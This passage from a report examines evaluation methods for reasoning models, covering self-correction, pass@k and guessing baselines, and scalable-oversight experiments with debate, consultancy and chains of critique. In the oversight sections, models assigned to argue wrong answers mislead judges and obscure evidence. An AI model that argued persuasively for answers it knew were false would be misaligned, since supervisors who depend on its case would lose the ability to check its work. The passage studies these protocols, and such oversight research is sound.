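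Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, used similar cues on answers that could be right or wrong. They prompted early open reasoning models with "Wait" or "Alternatively" to continue for 40 more steps on 90 AIME problems. No model turned more than 10% of answers from wrong to right. QwQ and the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so their accuracy fell. The accuracy of three others rose at first and then fluctuated. The two larger distilled models kept at least 70% of their wrong answers, so training to reason had not removed the tendency to stay with a first answer.

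Results for newer models are better but still mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions, critique their answers and revise them, with instructions not to assume the answer was right or wrong. The table gives their results on 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

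| Model | First answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 15.5% | 9.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |

The flows are shares of all questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's flows were almost equal, as they would be if it had just answered again. A loop guided by the answer key would still have recorded a gain of nearly 13 points. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made statistically significant gains, which can't come from exclusion.

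Compared with the benchmark's questions that list options, four of the five models gained more on those without options, where DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if short lists of options gave models an advantage, but the tasks also differ, so the gap may not be due to format alone.

The largest gains came on logic problems where the model had to set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model lost more than 2.1 points through broken answers. Finding a solution is hard, but a model can reliably check one without an answer key by going through the formula clause by clause. Some of the improvement may come from the instructions, since only the second prompt told the model to check each clause.

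Tie and colleagues found a similar contrast between two benchmarks. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised scores by 8.2 points on AQuA's maths problems but by only 1.1 on CommonSenseQA. Chain-of-Verification raised them by 9.9 points on AQuA and lowered them by 1.4 on CommonSenseQA. Both benchmarks have five options per question, so the number of options can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a model can recheck a calculation but has little to check a commonsense judgement against. The study used only about 100 questions from each benchmark, so small changes could easily be due to chance.

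Gains are harder to interpret when the first accuracy is below chance, because switching answers at random then improves accuracy. Stav and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose compilers screened out questions that leading models could already answer. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, the level expected from guessing among five options. It changed 63% of its initially correct answers. If it had changed its wrong answers at the same rate, picking at random among four other options, its accuracy would have reached 18.6%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from switching away from first answers that were less accurate than guesses.

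## Repeated sampling and pass@k

In repeated sampling, the model starts afresh on each attempt, so it can't use earlier answers to rule out options. Suppose it answers the planet question four times and gives Saturn, Saturn, Jupiter and Saturn. Only the third answer is right, but the question counts as solved under pass@k, which requires just one correct answer among the k samples.

The evaluator then uses the answer key to find that answer, but a user without the key would have to choose among the samples, and a majority vote would choose Saturn. Independent samples can also repeat an option, so they cover a short list more slowly than elimination, which never repeats one.

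### Estimating pass@k

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. Evaluators don't know p, and if they draw only k samples, each question counts as either 0 or 1, which makes the result noisy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use an estimator that comes from research on code generation. They draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

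1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer.

For example, suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and the evaluator wants pass@3. Of the 120 ways to choose three samples from the ten, 56 include only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 48.8%. That shortcut is too low on average because chance errors in the measured rate raise the expected value of (1 − p)^k. The estimator has no such bias for any k up to n.

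### How quickly guesses cover the answers

A model that picks at random among M options has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/M)^k. If it never repeated an option, its chance of success would be k/M, which is the random-elimination baseline for a model whose first answer is also a guess.

| Possible answers | 4 samples | 4 guesses without repeats | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.8% | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
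| 4 | 68.4% | 100% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 80% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 40% | 81.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 22.6% |

Repeats waste some of the guesses, but samples are cheap. With four options, sixteen of them make up for nearly all the waste.

Real models seldom guess evenly among the options. A model that gives the same wrong option every time gains nothing from more samples. If a model gives the right option with a probability of just 1%, it will find it within 256 samples 92% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@32 scores of 50% to 85% on GPQA-Diamond. Random guessing among the benchmark's usual four options would score over 99.9%. If the models saw the options, they must have kept choosing wrong ones on many questions.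 The guessing curve therefore measures how much luck could contribute, and subtracting it from a score would make little sense.

Guessing is less likely to succeed when answers are numeric, but it still can. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, uniform random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time in 256 samples and 64% in 1,024. A model's guesses also cluster on plausible numbers. Yue and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B many times to answer the 30 AIME 2024 problems without reasoning. They classed a problem as guessable if the model was occasionally right, in less than about 5% of attempts, and removed the 12 problems that met this criterion.

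Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Beyond Pass@k*. They tested models on generated probability problems with numerical answers, but the test set had only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, a version of Qwen2.5-7B without task-specific training reached a pass@k of 100%.

### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

The weakness of pass@k matters most in a dispute about how reasoning models learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples several answers to each training problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This usually raises single-attempt accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions that the base model (the version before this training) already finds occasionally.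 Pass@k with a large k seems a natural test because it gives full credit for rare solutions.

When questions have only a few answer options, comparing models by pass@k can be misleading. Suppose a base model guesses at random on every four-option question. After training, it answers 70% of the questions correctly every time and the other 30% wrongly every time. Its single-attempt accuracy rises from 25% to 70%, but its pass@16 falls from 99% to 70%. Judged by pass@16, the base model seems able to solve more questions than the trained model, although it cannot solve any.

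Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models typically overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

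The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results over the course of training on olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. MATH-500 is an easier set that the researchers didn't use for training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
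| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently surpass trained ones, but some of their own results don't support this. At k = 256, models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test set, and all six did on MATH-500. The steady decline as training continues is clearer evidence.

Guessing could explain some of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem for their AIME curves, and with that many attempts, random guessing among the thousand possible answers would solve about 19 of 30 problems. But when they removed the guessable problems, the base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

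They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, meaning those it got right in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving aside an unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks are good evidence that the base model's solutions were not just luck, though the AIME sample is tiny.

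Loss of variety is another possible cause, since a model that gives nearly the same answer every time benefits little from extra samples. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so variety explains only part of the gap. Pass@k can also show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. A model trained by distillation, meaning on a stronger model's written solutions, had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k measured.

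### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the answer and the written chain of thought are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c is the number of samples that pass both checks.

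Requiring sound reasoning as well as a right answer can lower pass@k substantially. If 20 of 1,000 samples have the right answer but only 2 of those have sound reasoning, ordinary pass@100 is about 88%, while the stricter score is 19%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had also found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them.

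The other benchmarks gave less support. Results differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model also soon found sound solutions, and did not improve on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training data, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, did not prepare the model for Minerva's physics questions and freer answer formats.

Their result also depends on the judge, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Even a small error rate matters at a large k. If a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 100 times and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of such solutions, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one. Wen and colleagues had the judge assess each solution several times, and the trained model still scored well when every assessment had to be favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. It is harder to rule out that the judge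 wrongly rejects valid solutions. Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is complete, so the judge may reject a valid solution that skips steps, and base models may write more of those.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues found that a base model can usually produce at least one valid solution to the hard problems it solves, while Wen and colleagues found that valid solutions are more common after training. The base model might still catch up on CoT-Pass@K beyond 1,024 samples. Programming is a better test because guessing rarely works, but the results there also conflict. Wen and colleagues cite another team's model, AceReason-Nemotron, which kept its lead over its base model on a programming benchmark as k grew.

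Wen and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of training makes sound reasoning more common as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Their proof implies that the effect is weaker when there are few answer options. With four options, faulty reasoning can be right about a quarter of the time by luck, and those lucky answers earn the same reward as soundly reasoned ones.

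### Rare solutions that disappear in training

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines which problems a model loses the ability to solve when training raises its accuracy on one attempt but lowers it on many. Zhou calls this pattern pass@k inversion and proposes that it occurs because training rarely samples the solutions it needs to preserve. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples eight answers, there is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong. There is then no correct answer to reward, and training on other problems can change the model so that the rare solution disappears.

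Zhou expects the losses to occur on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but still has a reasonable chance of solving within 256 attempts. In a study of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by 39 points after training. On the Omni-MATH test set as a whole, pass@256 fell much less, from 69.1% to an average of 68.3% over three training runs, and on MATH-500 it rose by a point.

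The study supports Yue and colleagues less strongly than it first appears to. The scores of the base model and the first training run match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal at both k = 1 and k = 256 on both benchmarks, so it is unclear whether this is an independent replication. Zhou's tables also list about 654 lost boundary problems but only about 201 lost problems of all kinds, which cannot both be simple counts from the same set.

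Some of the lost solutions may have been lucky guesses, and losing those would do no harm. A boundary problem must have a success rate between roughly 0.2% and 10%, which is about what a model might achieve by guessing a plausible number, and Zhou's program checks only the final answer. Applying Wen and colleagues' test to the lost problems would show how many originally had sound solutions.

Zhou's proposed remedy suggests the decline is avoidable. Before training on a problem, the method samples eight answers from the base model. If all eight are wrong, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of training it as usual. Pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test set rose to 73.0%, above the base model's, and single-attempt accuracy reached 29.0%, compared with 25.1% after ordinary training.

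### Leaving out multiple-choice questions

Several research groups now exclude multiple-choice questions from their pass@k results. In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) train one model on questions that another model writes from documents. They report single-attempt accuracy on multiple-choice exams such as GPQA-Diamond but leave purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of their pass@k curves, because repeated guessing among a few options would inflate the scores. On four mathematics benchmarks without answer options, their trained model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 128.

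They also included BIG-Bench Extra Hard because they considered its range of possible answers broad enough to limit guessing. On this benchmark, the base model overtook the trained one at k = 4. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model giving more consistent and less varied answers on general reasoning. But the benchmark contains multiple-choice questions, including the 400 that Stav and colleagues used to test self-correction. Guessing may have helped the base model here, on the only one of the five benchmarks where the curves crossed. Separate curves for the questions with and without options would show whether it did.

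In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) removed every multiple-choice problem from their sample of MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, leaving 114 problems. VL-Rethinker-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, was ahead of its base model up to k = 4 but fell behind as k grew. Yue and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice questions from their image benchmarks and found the same pattern. Guessing among listed options therefore cannot be the whole reason base models overtake trained ones. Chen and colleagues' mathematics results show that base models don't always do so, and the training method may be part of the reason.

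Another response is to limit k. Le and colleagues stop at 32, arguing that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck and makes models harder to tell apart. This limit is sensible for AIME, where 32 uniform random guesses would succeed about 3% of the time, but the same number of guesses would almost always succeed on a four-option question. An evaluator could draw up to 51 samples from a thousand possible answers and keep the success rate of random guessing below 5%, whereas with four options even one guess succeeds 25% of the time.

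An evaluation that stops at a low k can also miss the disputed effect, in which the base model overtakes the trained model as k grows. In Zhou's results on the Omni-MATH test set, the model after ordinary training was still 3 points ahead of its base model at k = 64 but had fallen behind by k = 256. Le and colleagues found trained models ahead on all six of their benchmarks at k = 32, which is compatible with either side of the dispute.

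### Requiring several correct answers

An evaluator can require a model to solve a problem repeatedly instead of just once. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They compare two imaginary models that are both right half the time. The first has a 50% chance on every problem, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for the first model and stays at 50% for the second. Cover@0.8 is 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

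They also show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights of k(1 − τ)^(k−1). The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1), so it falls from 50% at k = 1 to about 0.4% at k = 256. At a large k, the score therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds rather than how often.

Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and several versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, on five kinds of generated mathematics problems that differed from the training problems. The starting model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. On the probability problems, the starting model had a large lead in pass@k when k was high, but the share of problems it solved dropped sharply when at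 least 2.5% of its attempts had to be correct.

The threshold has to suit the number of options. A random guesser is right 25% of the time on a four-option question, so given enough samples it would meet a threshold of 20% on nearly every question. A threshold of 80% would exclude random guessing, but a model that always answers C would still get full credit on every question where C is right. Evaluators can detect this by reordering the options.

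*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) describes a similar metric, G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a chosen fraction of k samples are correct. With four options and 16 samples, a random guesser gets at least one right answer 99% of the time and at least two 94% of the time, so requiring a second right answer does little to rule out guessing. The guesser gets eight or more right only 2.7% of the time.

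These scores take less work than judging the reasoning, but they measure reliability, and the dispute about reinforcement learning is over what a model can do at all. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts would fail any reasonable threshold, but CoT-Pass@K would count the proof if the judge recognised it as valid. If a program can check the proofs, ordinary pass@k is enough.

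## Debate and chains of critique in oversight experiments

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one approach in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Unlike a model in a retry loop, the judge gets no oracle feedback along the way that an answer is wrong. In most experiments, however, the judge knows that exactly one of the two answers is right, and so can choose one by rejecting the other.

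### Rejecting one answer to choose the other

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a debate between two models about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One model defends the true statement, that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The other claims that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic travel was not viable. A judge who remembers that Concorde carried passengers can reject the second statement, and so choose the first, without knowing about the ban.

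Debate is meant to work partly by elimination. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so a debater should be able to point out errors that the judge would have missed. Rejecting an answer because of such an error is ordinary reasoning by elimination. The judge can then infer that the other answer is right because the format allows only two answers.

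That step can help the judge a lot. Suppose a judge with no initial preference finds a flaw in one side's case, and such flaws are four times as likely in a case for a wrong answer as in a case for the right one. If there are only two possible answers, the probability that the other side's answer is right rises from 50% to 80%. If there are four and the debate covers only two, the same flaw raises that probability from 25% to 31%, and even a conclusive refutation would raise it only to 33%.

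Experimenters also use the answer key before the debate starts, to make sure that one of the two answers is right. Cutting a four-option question to two options raises the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 50%. This higher baseline cannot explain a difference between two protocols that use the same pair of answers, but the two-option format may make such a difference larger than it would be with a longer list.

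Researchers compare debate with several simpler arrangements. In one of these, consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. The model defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, or, in open consultancy, an answer it chooses itself.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | What a decisive flaw reveals | Accuracy from always trusting the first speaker |
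|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and two answers | – | – |
| Assigned consultancy | A case for one answer, wrong half the time | The other answer is right | 50% |
| Open consultancy | A case for the answer the model prefers | The other answer is right | The model's own accuracy |
| Two-answer debate | A case for each answer | The other answer is right | 50% |
| Proposer and critic | One proposed answer and a critic's opinion of it | The proposed answer is wrong, but not which answer is right | The proposer's own accuracy |

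### Early results with two answers

The three early studies that set the pattern all reduced multiple-choice questions to two candidate answers, usually the right one and a distractor. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY and hid the passage from the judge, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used models as judges and extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images.

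All three found that judges were less accurate with assigned consultancy than with debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many of the errors in the study by Michael and colleagues arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

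A win over assigned consultancy is weak evidence that debate helps, since half of the consultants are trying to mislead the judge. Direct answering is a better comparison because it measures what the judge could do without help. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat direct answering. Much of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters quoting a passage that the judge could not see, which is useful but different from helping the judge find an error in visible material.

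### Human and model judges

Carro and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the same two statements before and after the debate, so narrowing the options to two cannot have caused any improvement.

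Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). With assigned consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages give the following counts:

| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
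| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of the judges' initial wrong answers than debate did, but it failed because it also overturned almost half of their right ones. If the researchers had used an answer key to select only judges who were wrong at first, consultancy would have looked like the better protocol.

The binary format was the same in both conditions. A consultancy judge who recognized a false case could also infer that the other statement was true. Yet these judges gained nothing, so the format alone does not produce an improvement. The judges apparently needed an opponent to show them where a case was weak, or at least to present the other side.

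The size of the improvement is less certain. The debate group started below 50%, where changing answers at random tends to help. If 23 randomly chosen judges had changed their answers, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points, compared with the actual 16. The final score is also close to chance, since 92 people flipping coins would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. The 9-point gap between the two protocols' final scores could also be due to chance with groups of this size. The strongest evidence for debate is that 19 of the changes were corrections and only 4 were new errors.

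Most of the gain came from judges who had a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a working supersonic aircraft. Of these 45 judges, 9 were right before the debate and 20 after it, which is still fewer than half. Among the 47 judges whose general belief was correct, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33.

Another 89 judges read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. Rejecting the false statement they had just read about would not answer the new question, so success would suggest that they had learned something more general. They scored 58.4%, almost the same as the first group, but this was not significantly above chance. Elimination could still help them, because all the false statements on a topic follow from the same false belief. A judge newly convinced that supersonic airliners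 existed could reject the next false statement too.

Consultancy also raised the judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, even though their accuracy fell slightly. Under debate, their confidence rose from 58% to 68%. Combined verdicts were more accurate than individual ones. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among groups of three judges who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

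#### Models as judges

The results for model judges were mixed. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers did not try to give them any prior belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
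| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma, the smallest of these models, dropped to no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could add little. To make the task harder, Carro and colleagues gave each judge a system prompt with either a true or a false belief about the topic, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 60.1%, while that of the other three large models changed by less than 2 points. These results are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

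The paper's title is a little too sweeping, since some models did correct their judgments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also fit the earlier results with hidden passages. They did not have experts check the statements, and the task depended more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

### When the judge knows the model's answer

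A supervisor often knows which answer the AI system prefers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether arguments for both sides help in this situation. In the experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. A language model's own answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Everyone could question the model before giving a final answer. Half first read arguments that a model had written for each option.

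Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not significant. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

The arguments did help where the model was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both sides were significantly more accurate on these questions. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Their average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in that answer to about 74%, compared with about 83% for the other group.

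With two options, these findings may be the same thing, because trusting a wrong answer less means trusting the right one more. General caution would then be enough to raise accuracy wherever the model is mistaken. If the arguments had improved people's judgment, they should have responded more differently to right and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues tested for this and found no significant effect. But general caution should also have lowered accuracy where the model was right, and they saw no such drop, so caution may not be the whole explanation.

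Across both groups, participants were right in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, which is worse than a coin flip. In 20 of the 72, the model's own replies supported the right answer. In 40, participants found a contradiction in its replies or combined pieces of information to work out the answer. These 40 cases are better evidence of real checking than the accuracy figures, although the method would fail against a model that is consistently wrong.

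A second study gave 106 freelancers more time, internet access and the model's argument for its preferred answer. Half also received a model-written list of questions to research. The list made no overall difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped the guarantee that one side is right. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic then agrees or disagrees. Both are wrong if the critic endorses a faulty solution. The judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The judge can still get this label right by guessing, but rejecting a solution does not reveal the correct one, and a bad objection from the critic does not prove that the solution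 is correct.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. The judge could see the full problem and the proposed solution. The comparison condition was open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

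| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

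With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three pairings that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. The critic could point to a test input on which a program failed, or to an example that the proposed rule did not fit. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain, so extra computation probably does not explain the gain there.

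The judge cannot have made these gains by choosing the opposite of a refuted answer, so they are better evidence for the intended mechanism than most two-answer debates provide. But the judge could have made them by deferring to the critic. Wherever debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would show the same pattern, and would gain nothing on the other two pairings, where critic and judge were about equally good.

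Elasky and colleagues argue that the judge must also check what the critic says. In transcripts of correct verdicts reached with a critic, judges in the three successful pairings did their own verification 91 to 100% of the time, compared with 16 to 53% in the other two. This makes it less likely that the successful judges simply copied the critic. But the study had only five pairings, and each met either both conditions or neither, so it cannot separate their effects.

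Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique was about as good as a full debate for labelling answers.

### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) start from the common observation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They propose that criticising a critique is easier still, so when work is too hard to check directly, a supervisor could oversee it by judging critiques of it, or critiques of those critiques.

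In one experiment, 32 graduates answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered from scratch. Critics saw two of these answers, with the reasoning behind them, and then gave their own. Second-order critics saw the same two answers and two critiques. Critics at every level could reject everything they had read and choose another option.

On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the first answers to 82.5% for the critics and 90.6% for the second-order critics. In a further round, third-order critics reached 93.8%. The time per question hardly changed.

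The critics may have had an easier task because the earlier answers narrowed the choice. If errors are independent, two people who are each right 66.3% of the time will both be wrong 11.4% of the time, so about 89% of pairs will include a correct answer. A critic who assumes that one of the two people is right has at most two options left to consider, although this is not strictly exclusion, because nobody has marked any option wrong.

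A critic could do well even without comparing the arguments. Suppose everyone either knows the answer to a mathematics question or guesses among four options. An accuracy of 66.3% then means that they know 55% of the answers. A critic who gives their own answer when they know it, and otherwise copies one of the two earlier answers at random, would be right

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.663 = 84.8%

of the time. If second-order critics did the same but copied one of the critiques, they would reach 92.1%. Both figures are slightly higher than the actual results. The next table applies the same calculation to the other subjects.

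| Subject | First answer | Critique | Second-order critique | At least one of two answers right | Critic who answers if sure, otherwise copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 84.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 83.7% |
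| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The last two columns are estimates that assume different people know the answers to different questions. If everyone gets the same questions wrong, fewer pairs include a right answer and copying helps less. The calculation therefore does not prove that the critics copied, but it does mean that the improvement alone is weak evidence that they evaluated the reasoning well.

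#### The two voting baselines

Wen and colleagues compared the critics with two kinds of vote. The first, majority voting, takes the most common answer and uses as much work as the critique it is compared with. A second-order critique depends on two answers, two critiques and the final judgment, so they compared it with a vote among five first answers or among three critiques. On mathematics these votes reached 81.8% and 86.6% respectively, below the 90.6% of the second-order critics, so voting among more responses does not explain the whole gain in that subject.

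However, the advantage over a vote among three critiques was only 4 points on mathematics, or less than three questions out of 64, and between 0 and 2.6 points in the other four subjects. On mathematics, a single first-order critique was about as accurate as a vote among five first answers.

The second baseline, naive voting, takes the most common answer among everything the critic has read and adds no new judgment. On mathematics it scored 66.4% for first-order critics and 81.3% for second-order critics. The real critics did much better, so they were not just following the majority. The first-order comparison provides almost no evidence of this, though, because a vote between two people who disagree is decided at random, which gives it the same expected accuracy as a single answer, 66.3%.

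Neither vote tests whether narrowing explains the gain, because a vote adds no new knowledge, while a critic can combine the narrower choice with what they already know. To separate the effect of narrowing from the effect of the reasoning, Wen and colleagues would have needed critics who saw the two chosen options without the reasoning behind them, but their human experiments included no such group.

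The closest they came was an analysis of models as critics, in which they sorted the results on questions that were hard for the models by whether the two answers shown were right.

| Answers shown | Gemma2 9B chose the right answer | Qwen2.5 14B chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
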